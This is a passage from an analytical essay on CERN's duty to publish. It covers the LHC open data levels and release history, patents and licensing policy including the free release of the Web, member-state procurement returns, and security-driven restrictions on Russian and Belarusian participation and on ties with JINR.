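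Since 2025 SCOAP3 has also raised or lowered its payments according to how well publishers meet criteria such as linking articles to data and software. Publishers can earn a point for letting reviewers and authors publish the referees' reports, but the average score for this in the 2025 results was zero. The journals' reviewing is so far about as private as the collaborations' own reviewing.

### Four levels of data

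A paper on the Higgs boson contains plots and tables, but a reader needs the collision data to repeat the analysis. For decades CERN had no common rule about releasing that data. In December 2020 the four large LHC collaborations (ALICE, ATLAS, CMS and LHCb) unanimously endorsed an Open Data Policy, which defines four levels of data (CERN, 2020).

| Level | What it contains | When it becomes public |
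|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published results, with extra tables and other details | With the paper |
| 2 | Simplified samples for teaching | When each experiment chooses |
| 3 | Reconstructed collisions, with the simulations and software that research needs | First releases within about five years of the end of a run; everything when the collaboration closes |
| 4 | Raw signals from the detector | Small samples, at the experiment's discretion |

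Level 3 is the level that matters for checking CERN's physics. "Reconstructed" means computers have used the detector's electrical signals to identify particles and calculate their directions and energies. The five-year timeline is a target, and an experiment may withhold data for longer while its members are analysing them.

Each collaboration has its own timetable within the policy. CMS publishes half of a period's data after six years and the rest within ten, according to Bellis and McCauley (2026) in *CMS Open Data*. But as long as CMS expects to record more collisions of a similar kind and energy, it will release no more than 20 per cent of the data from such collisions. ATLAS also has a 20 per cent limit, which the ATLAS physicist Zach Marshall thinks might hold back releases in the 2030s. Marshall (2026) gives the schedule in *Open Data and AI*.

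The main releases so far are listed below. The dates come from a working draft in which CERN reviewed its progress in 2023 and 2024, and the volumes come from Saiz (2024), *CERN Open Data Portal*. Run 1 is the LHC's first period of operation, which ended in early 2013, and Run 2 lasted from 2015 to 2018.

| Experiment | Main releases for research | Volume in October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| CMS | Full Run 1 proton data (December 2022), Run 1 heavy-ion data (September 2023), Run 2 proton data (April 2024) | 4,470 terabytes |
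| LHCb | First large release (December 2022), full Run 1 data (December 2023) | 800 terabytes |
| ATLAS | Proton data from 2015 and 2016 (July 2024), lead-ion data from 2015 (December 2024) | 165 terabytes |
| ALICE | First large release still to come when CERN wrote the draft | 8 terabytes |

CERN's public data portal opened in November 2014 with about 30 terabytes, as Naim (2025) recalls, and CERN now advertises more than five petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). CMS was preparing its 2017 collision data for release in April 2026, about nine years after recording them. ATLAS's total had grown to around one petabyte by May 2026, but almost all of that is simulation. Its proton collision data for research, with the accompanying simulations, take up only about 65 terabytes.

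An outsider can therefore redo CMS's half of the Higgs discovery from the full Run 1 data, and CMS supplies example code for one of the decays. ATLAS's half is harder to redo because its research releases begin with 2015 data. From the discovery period, ATLAS has published a simplified sample for teaching, released in 2016. It no longer actively supports its Run 1 data, so it may never release the full set.

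The collaborations keep most raw data internal for practical reasons. To use them, a physicist needs detailed knowledge of the detector, a lot of computing power and access to an enormous tape archive. Even collaboration members do not generally work on them directly, because a central team reconstructs the collisions for everyone. Reconstruction and later slimming also make the files much smaller. A fully reconstructed CMS collision takes about 3,000 kilobytes, while the two formats that CMS releases for Run 2 take about 50 kilobytes and 2 kilobytes per collision.

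Marshall's account suggests that these reasons are sincere. He says ATLAS releases about a tenth of its data because its resources are limited, and he had met no resistance inside the collaboration to releasing more when somebody made a reasonable case for it. CMS has released some raw data for a machine-learning project, though Marshall found little documentation with them. Money and storage are also constraints. CERN's computing department had promised storage for open data only until the end of 2025, and CMS plans to keep some datasets on tape, where a user may wait days or weeks for them. Nobody in these documents cites military sensitivity as a reason for withholding the data.

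### What the 2022 policy adds

The Open Data Policy applies to the LHC's main physics programme. The Open Science Policy, which the Director-General approved on 1 October 2022, applies to all of CERN and adds what a reader needs to use the results (CERN, 2022).

Data are of little use without software to read them, so the policy requires that people be able to analyse the experiments' data with open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse. CERN is to release its own software as open source "wherever possible" and to put hardware designs in a public repository, under licences discussed in the next section. It also has to run the archives and other infrastructure so that files keep a permanent identifier and remain usable when computer systems change.

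The obligations are strongest for papers and weaker for data and software. CERN's own authors must publish their research with open access, while visiting scientists, as under the General Conditions, are only encouraged to. The experiments are committed to sharing data, with the delays described above. The phrase "wherever possible" allows exceptions for software, but under CERN's plan for carrying out the policy, staff should document why CERN cannot release a program it has put a lot of work into, for example because of a specific security concern. A member state using the Convention's security reservation does not have to give such an explanation.

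CERN presents the policy as an expression of values in the Convention, but the Directorate can approve changes to it on its own. So far CERN has been widening the rules on software. It set up an Open Source Programme Office in 2023 and now treats its software as open source by default. On 15 September 2025 CERN (2025) released its first Open Science Report, covering 2023 and 2024. In the working draft for those years, over 96 per cent of CERN's articles are open access. According to CERN's *Open Science*, the report is to appear every two years, so the next one should come in 2027. The policy is also due for review about every two years, but CERN's *Open Science Policies* still lists the 2022 text as current. ATLAS has moved faster, adopting a software policy in February 2026 that makes openness the default. CERN's document server also has an ATLAS data access policy dated 11 June 2026.

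### Is a duty to publish finished work a weak one?

CERN publishes results once the people who produced them say they are finished. Until then the work is confidential, and even afterwards those people have first use of the data for years. A critic could fairly object that this leaves the duty in Article II.1 with little force, because a collaboration decides for itself when an analysis has become a result. Outsiders cannot demand an analysis that the collaboration never finishes, and no one can build a second LHC to check its work.

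The usual reply is that unchecked results would mislead people. In April 2011, for example, someone anonymously posted the summary of an internal ATLAS note on a physics blog. A few members of the collaboration believed they had seen signs of a Higgs boson at 115 GeV. Newspapers reported it, and within weeks ATLAS's reviewed analysis, with more data, found no such signs. Large collaborations routinely produce unfinished work like this note, but most outside readers had no way of knowing that.

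Review does not guarantee that a result is right, however. In December 2015, after the usual internal checks, ATLAS and CMS both showed a slight surplus of photon pairs at around 750 GeV. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about what it might be, but it was a statistical fluctuation and disappeared when the experiments collected more data in 2016. Both collaborations had been careful not to claim a discovery. Outside physicists could judge the evidence because the collaborations had stated its uncertainty and described their method. It seems to me that review is worth waiting for mainly because it gives readers the information they need to decide how far to trust a result, and less because it makes the result certain.

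That argument also cannot justify giving the collaborations first use of their data for years after publication. The policy allows them this time to understand their data and calibrations, but also to use the data for research before others can. This early access rewards physicists for the decades they spend designing and building a detector. Fewer would do that work if a stranger could publish from the detector's data on the first day. The bargain is reasonable, but it means that for several years the only people who can repeat an LHC analysis are colleagues of those who did it. CERN warns that even later, outsiders will lack the tacit knowledge that the collaborations have built up.

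ATLAS and CMS partly make up for this by checking each other. They built different detectors and analysed their collisions separately, so their agreement on 125 GeV was stronger evidence than either result alone. It would have been weaker evidence if each had seen the other's signal grow. A government would also struggle to suppress a finding, since it would have to keep most of a very large collaboration quiet. The critic has a stronger case about smaller experiments, where fewer people know the results and there is often no second experiment to check them.

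CERN's duty to publish is weak on timing but much stronger on subject matter. Reviewers check whether an analysis is sound, and the normal procedure has no step at which a government can object to its findings. A jointly controlled AI advisor might answer in seconds, with no collaboration to check the answer and no obvious point at which the answer counts as a result. Its owners would have to define that point before they could promise to publish anything.

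## Patents, licences and the interests of member-state industry

Patent law excludes scientific discoveries and theories, so nobody can patent the mass of the Higgs boson, but patents can cover equipment. CERN's engineers develop magnets, detectors, electronics and software for physics research, and some of these also have uses in hospitals and factories. A company may be willing to turn such a technology into a product only if its competitors cannot copy it. The governments that fund CERN would also like that company to be from one of their own countries.

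Some of the pressure on CERN to withhold its work is therefore commercial rather than military, so these technologies are a test of the precondition.

### What a patent makes public

An inventor who wants a patent has to describe the invention in a document that anyone can read. In return, a national patent office gives the inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling it in that country, normally for 20 years from the application date.

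Article II.1 covers the publication of results but does not mention their use. In its patent policy, CERN (2019) calls a patent a form of publication and patenting "entirely in line with CERN's mission". This reading is convenient for CERN, but it fits the text, because publishing is enough to satisfy the article. The distinction between publication and use hardly matters for a physics result, since anyone who can read it can use it. It matters only when the result is something a firm could build.

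Publishing and patenting conflict mainly over timing. An invention must be new when the inventor first applies for a patent, and CERN takes this to mean that nobody has made it public anywhere in the world before that date. A conference talk can destroy the right to a patent, and so can a meeting inside CERN if anyone present is from outside and has not signed a confidentiality agreement. CERN has many visiting researchers, so an engineer could easily lose the right to a patent through an informal conversation. CERN's rule for its staff is "patent first, publish after", and they may publish as soon as the application is filed.

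CERN began patenting late. The earliest patent in its records, for a way of measuring short pulses of light, dates from January 1988, and the French atomic energy commission was a joint applicant. CERN's Finance Committee later adopted a policy of protecting new technologies better, though CERN would still apply for patents only where it saw a significant market, according to *CERN aims to enhance technology transfer to industry*, a notice from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. CERN says it was responding to the wishes of its member states.

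### From the inventor's desk to a licence

The current rules are in CERN's *Policy on the Management of Intellectual Property in Knowledge Transfer Activities* (2020), which updates a policy from 2010. Knowledge transfer is CERN's name for passing its technology, under a written agreement, to industry or to research outside particle physics. CERN gave the 2020 policy to the Finance Committee for information, not for a vote.

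Engineers who develop a technology with uses outside particle physics should tell CERN's knowledge transfer experts, who check that CERN owns it, estimate its commercial potential and decide how to protect it. Nobody should make the technology public until the experts have decided. If it is an invention, they have to tell the inventor within four weeks whether CERN will seek a patent. The application still has to be written and filed after that, so the wait to publish can be longer than four weeks. If the inventor already has a paper on the way, the transfer group can choose to file before it has finished its assessments. The patent lawyers then have to work quickly, but the paper can appear on time.

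CERN usually doesn't patent its inventions. It considers a patent only if the invention has commercial potential, nobody disputes who owns it, an expert is available to help the future licensee, and the patent would make the technology easier to transfer or more attractive to companies. Patents are also expensive. In CERN's example, protecting one invention in ten countries costs about 250,000 Swiss francs over 20 years. After seven years, CERN should abandon a patent whose licences don't pay for its upkeep, unless the licensees expect that to change. Once a patent is abandoned, anyone may use the published invention. Elfering (2020), in a presentation at CERN that February, counted 17 patent families, each covering a single invention, and 48 patents in all.

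The 2020 policy also allows secrecy. CERN's staff discuss patentable inventions with outsiders under non-disclosure agreements, so that the inventions are still new when CERN files for a patent. That reason for confidentiality ends on the filing date. However, CERN also uses these agreements for know-how that it cannot protect in any other way, such as practical techniques for making a component, and the policy sets no end date for that confidentiality.

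In contract research, a company pays CERN to develop one of CERN's technologies for a particular market. CERN normally owns the results and keeps the right to publish "scientific results, possibly subject to reasonable delay to allow for protection". The policy does not define a reasonable delay or reserve a right to publish the technological results, which are what the company is paying for.

CERN may grant an exclusive licence, which shuts out the licensee's competitors, when bringing the technology to market needs a large investment that the licensee or its investors want to protect, or when an industrial partner has paid the full cost of the research. In either case, the licensee must exploit the technology, so a firm cannot buy the licence to keep a rival product off the market, and CERN keeps free use of the technology for its own science. For start-ups based on CERN technology, exclusivity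 must also have a time limit, cover only specific fields of application and depend on the company reaching agreed milestones (CERN, 2018). CERN takes no shares in these companies, which removes one reason to favour them.

Under the policy's general principles, dissemination has priority over revenue when the two conflict. This does not guarantee openness, because CERN's definition of dissemination includes commercial exploitation as well as publication. If only one company will develop a detector for hospitals, and only on exclusive terms, CERN can count the exclusive licence as dissemination. The principle does rule out holding a technology back for a higher price when a cheaper licence would spread it further.

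CERN also prefers to transfer technology to firms established in its member states, and it refuses transfers for military applications. The preference for members is in tension with the words "generally available". Firms in any country can read a published paper, so CERN can favour its members' firms only with something it controls, such as a patent licence, drawings or an expert's time. Without property rights and some confidentiality, CERN would have little to offer those firms that others did not already have.

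### A small accelerator for sale

CERN designed a compact accelerator, the high-frequency radiofrequency quadrupole (HF-RFQ), which uses rapidly alternating electric fields to focus and accelerate a beam of particles over a short distance. CERN has worked with partners on using it in proton therapy for cancer and in the analysis of cultural artefacts.

CERN filed an international patent application on 14 August 2015, according to *Knowledge Transfer*, a set of slides for potential licensees (Bilton, 2018). The application became public on 18 February 2016, and in February 2017 CERN took it forward in China, Europe, India, Israel and the United States. These dates suggest that CERN first filed in about August 2014. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the first filing, and CERN usually files in one country or region, files internationally within 12 months, and enters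 the other countries at month 30. After that first filing, CERN's engineers could have published the design themselves without losing the patent.

CERN kept the detailed technical drawings confidential. A patent application must contain enough detail for a skilled engineer to make the invention work, but this is much less than the detail in drawings a workshop can follow. A company that wants to make the accelerator pays a non-refundable lump sum and royalties on the products it sells. Expert help costs CHF 1,900 a day for customers in member states and more for others.

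A narrow reading of Article II.1 excludes accelerator drawings from the duty to publish, but on a broad reading CERN is withholding results and charging for them. Either way, the case counts against the idea that harmless research gets published as a matter of course. Bilton presents the confidential drawings as part of what a licensee pays for and does not mention security, although armed forces have sponsored research on similar accelerators.

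The revenue rule limits how much the inventors' colleagues can gain from such a deal. CERN divides net revenue from a licence into thirds, for the section or team that developed the technology, for its department and for a central knowledge transfer fund. But the section can receive at most CHF 100,000 a year from each case and the department at most CHF 200,000 a year. Suppose a licence brings in CHF 900,000 net in one year. Each third would be CHF 300,000, so both ceilings apply:

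| Recipient | One third (CHF) | Annual ceiling (CHF) | Amount received (CHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section or team | 300,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Department | 300,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Knowledge transfer fund | 300,000 | none | 600,000 |

All annual revenue from a case above CHF 600,000 goes to the fund, which pays for more transfer projects. The other shares go into operating budgets, not anybody's salary. A team leader can buy equipment with CHF 100,000, but it's hard to imagine one withholding an important paper for it.

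### The release of the Web

CERN has given away at least one invention of enormous value, the World Wide Web. Tim Berners-Lee proposed it there in 1989 so that scientists and institutes around the world could share information. Robert Cailliau, his first collaborator on the project, recalls in *Twenty years of a free and open www* that in 1992, when the world had fewer than 50 web servers, the two men were wondering how to spread the Web. CERN owned the rights, and universities were patenting their inventions to make money. People at CERN proposed several pricing schemes. CERN could have charged a royalty for every installation, or the inventors could have bought the Web from CERN for a lump sum and started a company, which was Cailliau's first inclination.

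They had a practical reason not to charge. The University of Minnesota had begun asking for royalties on Gopher, a competing system, and its use had stagnated. The Web was also still only some standards and a few plain programs, and Cailliau did not think it was patentable. He writes that they were more interested in making something useful than in getting rich, so they released it freely, "following the spirit of the CERN Convention".

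Making this official took about six months. CERN's lawyers had never handled anything like it, and the laboratory belonged to about twenty member states. iRights.info's *The World Wide Web* says that Berners-Lee and Cailliau had to convince their superiors. Scientific American's *The World Wide Web Became Free 20 Years Ago Today* quotes Berners-Lee recalling that worried users accosted him in corridors. Two directors, Walter Hoogland and Helmut Weber, signed the document on 30 April 1993 (Dinmore, 2023, *30 years of a free and open Web*). In it, CERN gave up all intellectual property rights in the basic browser, the basic server and a library of shared code.

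CERN Courier's *CERN's ultimate act of openness* (2019) calls the release of the Web software "arguably" a consequence of the Convention's openness requirement. The qualifier seems right, because if CERN's lawyers had thought that Article II.1 required a free release, nobody would have needed to discuss prices. CERN could have described the Web fully in a report, charged for the software and claimed to have met its duty to publish. The Convention's influence was more indirect. Forty years of publishing had made free release normal, and the treaty gave two engineers a respectable argument to take to management.

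That is only moderately strong evidence that principle explains CERN's openness. The failure of Gopher's royalties was also a reason for openness, and nobody in 1993 knew how much money was at stake. CERN Courier suggests that CERN would do the same again even knowing what the Web became, though it would now use an open-source licence. This is weak evidence, because CERN gives up nothing by saying so in hindsight.

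CERN soon discovered that by giving up every right to the Web software, it had also given up the power to stop a company from turning the code into a closed product. For the next version, in November 1994, it kept the copyright and granted everyone a free and irrevocable right to use and change the software. Smith and Flückiger explain in *Licensing the Web* that CERN later came to prefer copyleft licences, under which anyone who distributes a modified version must pass on the same freedoms. A property right can therefore protect openness as well as restrict it. CERN has applied the idea to equipment with its Open Hardware Licence. The second version, from 2020, lets designers choose whether people who distribute improved designs must share the improvements.

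CERN favours open source for its own programs but does not require it. CERN's *Policy on Software Dissemination* (2017) recommends open source for general-purpose tools and for software used mostly in universities. When CERN owns all the code, the policy recommends a proprietary licence if, for example, the program has a specialised use and a commercial partner is interested, or if versions made by non-experts could harm CERN. Most CERN software includes other people's code, which often leads to an open-source licence. In 2018, CERN recommended against patenting software and listed no software patents in its portfolio.

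### Contracts as a return on membership

Firms in CERN's member states gain far more from selling to CERN than from licences. CERN's procurement spending in 2025 was CHF 633 million, including externally funded purchases for the experiments, according to its *Annual Procurement Report 2025*.

CERN calculates each state's industrial return to track which countries receive its spending. The return is the state's percentage share of CERN's spending on supplies over four years, divided by its percentage share of contributions to the budget. If a country pays 10 per cent of the budget and its firms win 5 per cent of the spending, its return is 0.5. The calculation excludes utilities, purchases with external funds, long-running services on the site and goods from non-member states. A member state with a return of at least 1 is "well balanced". Associate members, which pay less and have fewer rights,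 count as well balanced once they reach a ceiling.

CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* contains the current list, which runs from March 2026 to February 2027. Only seven full members are well balanced for supplies: Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Estonia, France, Italy, Spain and Switzerland. Germany, which pays the most, and the United Kingdom are poorly balanced. Norway and Israel are the only members below 0.4. CERN counts that as progress, because its target was no more than three such countries by the end of 2025.

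CERN adjusts its tenders to help states whose firms get too little of its business. *CERN Tips for bidding*, an older guide for British firms, describes an alignment rule under which a bidder from a poorly balanced state wins outright with the lowest price. If the lowest bidder is from a well-balanced state, CERN negotiates with the next two, provided they come from poorly balanced states. CERN's *Guidelines for Limited Tendering* also allow it to restrict some tenders to the 12 countries with the lowest returns, if it expects enough competition among them. These countries currently include the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Sweden, but not Germany.

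A government that wants an economic return on its contribution can press for contracts without asking CERN to keep any physics secret, and it can measure its success to two decimal places. This probably makes the duty to publish easier for member states to accept, because a government whose manufacturers are winning enough contracts doesn't need exclusive rights to the discoveries.

Procurement moves some knowledge into private hands. A supplier that learns to make a better vacuum pump for CERN is not bound by Article II.1 and can patent what it learns. AlphaGalileo's *New study highlights CERN's socio-economic contributions as a global research hub* reports that firms with a first CERN order between 2016 and 2024 increased their stock of patents by 15 per cent on average within five years, compared with similar firms that had no dealings with CERN. Their turnover rose by 14 per cent. The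 comparison may overstate CERN's effect, since it tends to buy from capable firms that might have done well anyway. In a survey by CERN, 75 per cent of suppliers with contracts over CHF 50,000 in 2022 and 2023 said they had developed new products after working with the laboratory, though suppliers have some reason to please a customer. If these figures are roughly right, a good deal of the commercially useful knowledge that CERN's work generates falls outside its duty to publish.

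### Should taxpayers pay twice?

Governments fund CERN's research, so it seems wrong to charge their citizens again for using it. In Science 2.0's *CERN wants patents on its taxpayer-funded developments*, CERN spokesman James Gillies attributes the laboratory's traditional dislike of patents to its member states, of which there were then 20. They did not want to pay to use inventions in their own countries, and CERN had to find a way to protect its technology without "double-billing member states".

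The objection that royalties make the public pay twice is strongest when the licensee is a public hospital or university, since the same public might fund both the research and the royalty. CERN normally gives academic institutions better terms for non-commercial licences, though they still have to cover at least the cost of the paperwork. The objection is weaker when the licensee is a company. A firm that uses a CERN patent for free and sells the product at the market price has received a subsidy, and taxpayers who funded the research still pay full price for the product. Charging the firm returns some of the money to CERN.

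Free release also lets companies from countries that paid nothing use the technology on the same terms as everyone else. According to Krige, this is how the United States stood to gain from an open CERN. If taxpayers in Spain or Poland want their own firms to get preferential treatment, patents are one of the few ways to provide it.

In practice CERN charges little for licences, aiming only to cover the cost of its patent portfolio as a whole. In 2012 it began offering some patented technologies royalty-free, including under exclusive licences (New, 2012, *European Nuclear Lab CERN Launches New "Easy IP" Plan*). Giovanni Anelli, who ran the transfer group, explained that some of them were at too early a stage for a company to risk investing. The objection supports low prices and short exclusive periods rather than an end to patenting, and CERN has adopted something close to both.

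### Private money for the next collider

Private donors have pledged money towards the Future Circular Collider, which CERN proposes to build after the LHC. A donor could in principle want something in return, such as early access to a technology or a say in what CERN publishes.

Under the last paragraph of Article VII of the Convention, the Director-General may accept gifts only if they carry no conditions "inconsistent with the purposes of the Organization". The publication duty is in Article II, headed "Purposes", so accepting a gift that came with a right to delay or veto physics papers would break the treaty. A gift that CERN must spend on the new collider would be allowed if the Council approves the collider, because building accelerators is one of the listed purposes. The Council also controls how much authority the Director-General has to accept gifts.

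Exclusive rights to a technology are a harder case, since CERN already sells those to companies. But CERN's fundraising policy (2022) defines a donation as an irrevocable contribution with no expectation of benefit, so a contribution made in exchange for a licence would not be a donation. The policy also forbids support that could impede CERN's independence, and in principle CERN does not raise funds from companies bidding for its contracts. Its fundraising report names supporters who give more than CHF 100,000 unless CERN has agreed otherwise, and that exception makes it harder for outsiders to check who might have influence.

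The pledges would conflict with the treaty only if the terms of a particular agreement did, not merely because they are private or large. The more realistic worry is that donors will influence which machine CERN builds. Article VII offers little protection against that, because a donor can favour one collider over another without placing any condition on the results.

### How far commerce cuts into the duty

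The later treaty that established ITER explicitly allows time to protect intellectual property before publication, a delay that CERN provides for only in its policies. ITER is a fusion experiment in southern France that China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building together under the treaty, which dates from 2006. *Article 10 Information and Intellectual Property* requires the organisation to publish its scientific results or make them widely available in some other way "after a reasonable period of time to allow for the obtaining of appropriate protection". Apart from the delay, the wording is almost the same as CERN's.

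Fusion could become a large industry, so the ITER members had more commercial reason for secrecy than CERN's founders did. They still accepted a duty to publish, and they protected their commercial interests with a delay rather than a right to withhold scientific results. This suggests governments can accept publication in a field they expect to be commercially valuable, as long as they have time to file patents first. However, the agreement leaves members considerable latitude, because it doesn't say how long a "reasonable period" is and its wider promise covers only "appropriate" dissemination.

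Commercial interests delay publication at CERN only briefly. The knowledge transfer group has four weeks to decide whether to seek a patent, and the inventor can publish once the application is filed. Physicists who want first use of their own collision data delay far more of CERN's output than companies do, and they delay it for years. Contract research is the only type of agreement for which the policy expressly mentions a delay to publication, and it accounted for only 3 of the 89 knowledge transfer contracts that CERN signed in 2025. Another 28 were licences, and 32 were for joint research and development.

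The loss of scope is more serious because it can last. Drawings, manufacturing know-how and some software may stay confidential for as long as they are worth selling. CERN decides whether something is a scientific result or a technology, and it has a financial interest in that decision, even if the ceilings keep the interest small for the people most closely involved. If Article II.1 is read broadly, commercial interests override the duty to publish this material, whereas on the narrow reading the duty never covered it.

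Commercial interests hardly affect the publication of physics results. A company that pays for contract research can ask CERN to delay publishing a scientific finding but cannot forbid publication, and no company can own a law of nature. Member states have obtained preferences for their firms in licences and contracts, as the interest explanation predicts, but have not interfered with the papers.

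This division works because at CERN the discovery and the machine are usually separate. They might not be in a joint AI advisor's answers. If a government asked it how to make a better battery, the answer could be both a scientific result and a patentable invention, and publishing it immediately would destroy the right to a patent in countries that require absolute novelty. The advisor's owners would probably want to delay publication for at least as long as ITER does.

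## Where state security limits CERN's openness

A government with security concerns could try to restrict what CERN publishes, who takes part in its work, or what equipment and know-how it passes on. CERN's duty to publish covers only its results. The Council chooses whom CERN works with, and national laws govern exports. Security restrictions have often affected people and equipment at CERN, but there is no publicly known case of one keeping a physics result secret. The closest case is a dispute over author lists that delayed journal papers in 2022 and 2023, although nobody objected to the physics in them.

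### Keeping military work at a distance

CERN applies the military exclusion to its licensees and partners as well as to itself. "No knowledge transfer for military applications" is one of the ten general principles in its 2020 intellectual property policy. CERN lists no exceptions to it, so it would presumably refuse even a member state's defence ministry.

The ban applies only to transfers under a written agreement, and nobody needs an agreement to read a paper. It can't cover open-source software either, because CERN follows the principles of the Open Source Initiative, which does not accept licences that exclude particular fields of use. CERN can refuse to license a detector to a missile manufacturer, but it can't stop the firm from reading about the detector or downloading CERN's open-source code.

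CERN has more control over its choice of partners. In his section of Altmann and colleagues, John Ellis describes an institute that proposed working with CERN. CERN ended the discussion after finding that the institute worked on ballistic missiles, much as it had lost interest in the group with the military lasers. Non-member countries sign co-operation agreements in which they promise to use the results only for non-military purposes. This is a little odd, because the results are public and an army in a country without an agreement can use them freely. The promise probably matters more for the skills that visitors learn at CERN.

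The skills people learn at CERN are the weak point in keeping its work peaceful. CERN treats its roughly 12,000 outside researchers as personnel and expects them to respect its peaceful mission, but Ellis admits that it is "difficult to monitor or control" whether they all do. An engineer who learned to build fast electronics at CERN could later build them in a weapons laboratory, and CERN might never find out.

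Some partner institutes fence off their military groups, which also shows how the security reservation works in practice. France's atomic energy commission, which shared CERN's earliest patent, has a separate directorate for nuclear weapons. France can keep that directorate's findings from CERN without breaking the Convention. It is uncertain whether any state has formally invoked the reservation, but a state would rarely need to, because it can rely on the reservation without giving notice, just by not disclosing its classified work.

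### Russia and Belarus

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, about 1,000 scientists from a few dozen institutes in Russia worked at CERN, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Russia was an observer at the Council rather than a member state, and its co-operation agreement with CERN renewed automatically every five years unless one side gave notice.

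The Council restricted participation in steps. CERN's June 2022 resolution, *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement*, lists the early steps.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 March 2022 | The Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutions |
| 25 March 2022 | It stopped granting contracts to new visitors from institutes in Russia and Belarus, and suspended joint events and seats on scientific committees |
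| 16 June 2022 | It declared that it intended to let the agreements with both countries end when they expired |
| 15 December 2023 | It confirmed that decision |
| 27 June 2024 | The agreement with Belarus expired |
| 30 November 2024 | The agreement with Russia expired |

In March 2022 the Council had considered suspending the agreements early. It let them expire instead, which gave the experiments more than two years to hand over the Russians' work. Fabiola Gianotti, then Director-General, said this was "leaving the door ajar" for scientific collaboration if conditions allowed, as Research Professional News reported in *Cooperation agreements will not be renewed after 2024 expiry*.

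CERN excluded institutes but continues relations with Russian and Belarusian scientists affiliated elsewhere, as it announced with the December decision (CERN, 2023). In September 2024, CERN expected the end of the Russian agreement to affect some 500 scientists, according to Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* (2024). About 90 found posts in Europe or the United States and could stay. CERN gave priority to people who could not safely return to Russia, some of whom had signed statements against their government, and to people essential to the accelerator or the experiments. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

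In the June 2022 resolution the Council recalled the military exclusion, but its main complaint was that aggression by one country against another "runs against the values for which the Organization stands". It did not mention a leak or a dangerous finding. The restrictions followed a war and applied to people rather than findings, as the interest explanation predicts. But Joachim Mnich, CERN's director for research and computing, told Physics Today that because of the Council's decision, CERN and its partners would have to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments and 50 million francs' worth of planned equipment. Governments that accept such costs are probably acting partly on moral conviction, though about aggression rather than openness.

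CERN had not reacted this way during the Cold War. In June 1968 its staff packed equipment for Serpukhov, a Soviet accelerator laboratory. Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia that August, but the first joint experiments at Serpukhov were still complete by the end of the year, according to *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World* (Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto, 2025). Czechoslovakia did not belong to CERN in 1968, whereas Ukraine was an associate member in 2022. The fighting in Ukraine has also been on a larger scale. Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting American scientific co-operation with the Soviet Union and its successors, supports the break because the war in Ukraine is "a hot war".

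The clearest earlier exclusion dates from 1993, when CERN barred Serbia and Montenegro to carry out a mandatory decision of the United Nations Security Council. Altmann and colleagues object that the sanctions on Russian science had no UN mandate. Hof and colleagues attribute CERN's exclusion of Russia to UN sanctions, but this looks like a slip, because Russia can veto any such measure in the Security Council. The objection is therefore accurate, but requiring a UN mandate would make it impossible to sanction Russia or any other permanent member of the Council, since each has a veto.

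By contrast, Russia still had a role in the fusion project ITER in September 2026 despite EU sanctions, according to the headline of Euronews' *The Russian exception* (2026). Fusion is closer to industry than particle physics is, so the sensitivity of the science can hardly explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that Russia is a full party to the ITER treaty, whereas the CERN Council could end its agreement with Russia by giving notice.

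Physicists at an excluded institute can still read every paper CERN publishes and eventually download the collision data. But they lose early access to the data, their say in how the experiments run and the practical knowledge that comes from working on a detector. Because these matter so much to physicists, CERN could impose a serious penalty and still meet its duty to publish. A state expelled from a joint AI advisor that published every answer might lose much less, mainly the right to choose the questions.

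### The exception for Dubna

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) is an intergovernmental laboratory at Dubna, north of Moscow. Eleven socialist states founded it in 1956 as a counterpart to CERN, on a site that had included secret military facilities. It now has 16 member countries. Its rules limit the use of its results to peaceful purposes, but Russia supplies nearly 80 per cent of its budget and 93 per cent of its staff.

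CERN's agreement with JINR would renew automatically in January 2025 unless one side gave six months' notice, so the Council's last regular chance to end it was in June 2024. Of the 23 member states at the time, 13 voted to end it, according to the Russian outlet T-invariant, whose account appears in Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024). The required two-thirds majority was 16. Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* reports that many of the others abstained and only Hungary clearly opposed ending the link. The agreement therefore renewed by default, even though most members had voted against it. If renewal had required a two-thirds vote instead, JINR would have had to leave.

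Ukrainian scientists argued that CERN's ties with JINR were a security risk. Borys Grynyov, Ukraine's delegate at the Council, warned that JINR was a "backdoor" through which Russian spies could reach the latest science, and said that some of its research had military uses. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on ATLAS, counted at least 78 institutes working with JINR that Western countries had sanctioned for supplying, or trying to supply, the Russian military. CERN replied in general terms that it does only peaceful research and that its relations with JINR were now largely symbolic.

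Spies would learn little about CERN's physics results this way, because they could wait for the papers. The warning is stronger for unpublished know-how, and Hryn'ova's figures raise a different worry, that CERN might be training people whose colleagues arm Russia. Hannes Jung, an emeritus physicist at DESY in Hamburg, thinks it is good to keep the link for communication and collaboration. His DESY colleague Alexander Glazov, who comes from Dubna, fears that young physicists with no route to CERN will turn to China or use their skills for military work at home.

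Glazov's fear has some support. Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow and is close to Vladimir Putin, called the break with CERN a "gift" that brought trained specialists back to Russia. He had reason to play down the loss, but he seems to have meant it, since he also forbade his institute's staff to keep their places at CERN by joining JINR. CERN and the institute therefore both restricted Russian scientists' participation.

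JINR scientists already involved with CERN may continue, but the two laboratories start no new projects and no new people may join. The Council's measures of March 2022 remain in place, according to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, a page for visiting researchers. The latest news on that page is the decision not to end the agreement.

### Whose institute goes on the paper?

A paper from one of the large LHC experiments lists thousands of authors and the institute each one works for. After Russia invaded Ukraine, several Russian institutes issued statements supporting the war. The CERN Council condemned those statements in March 2022, and many physicists did not want to be listed beside those institutes. DESY banned its staff from joint publications with Russian institutes. But removing the Russian authors would have denied credit to people who had done the work, some of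 whom had openly opposed the invasion.

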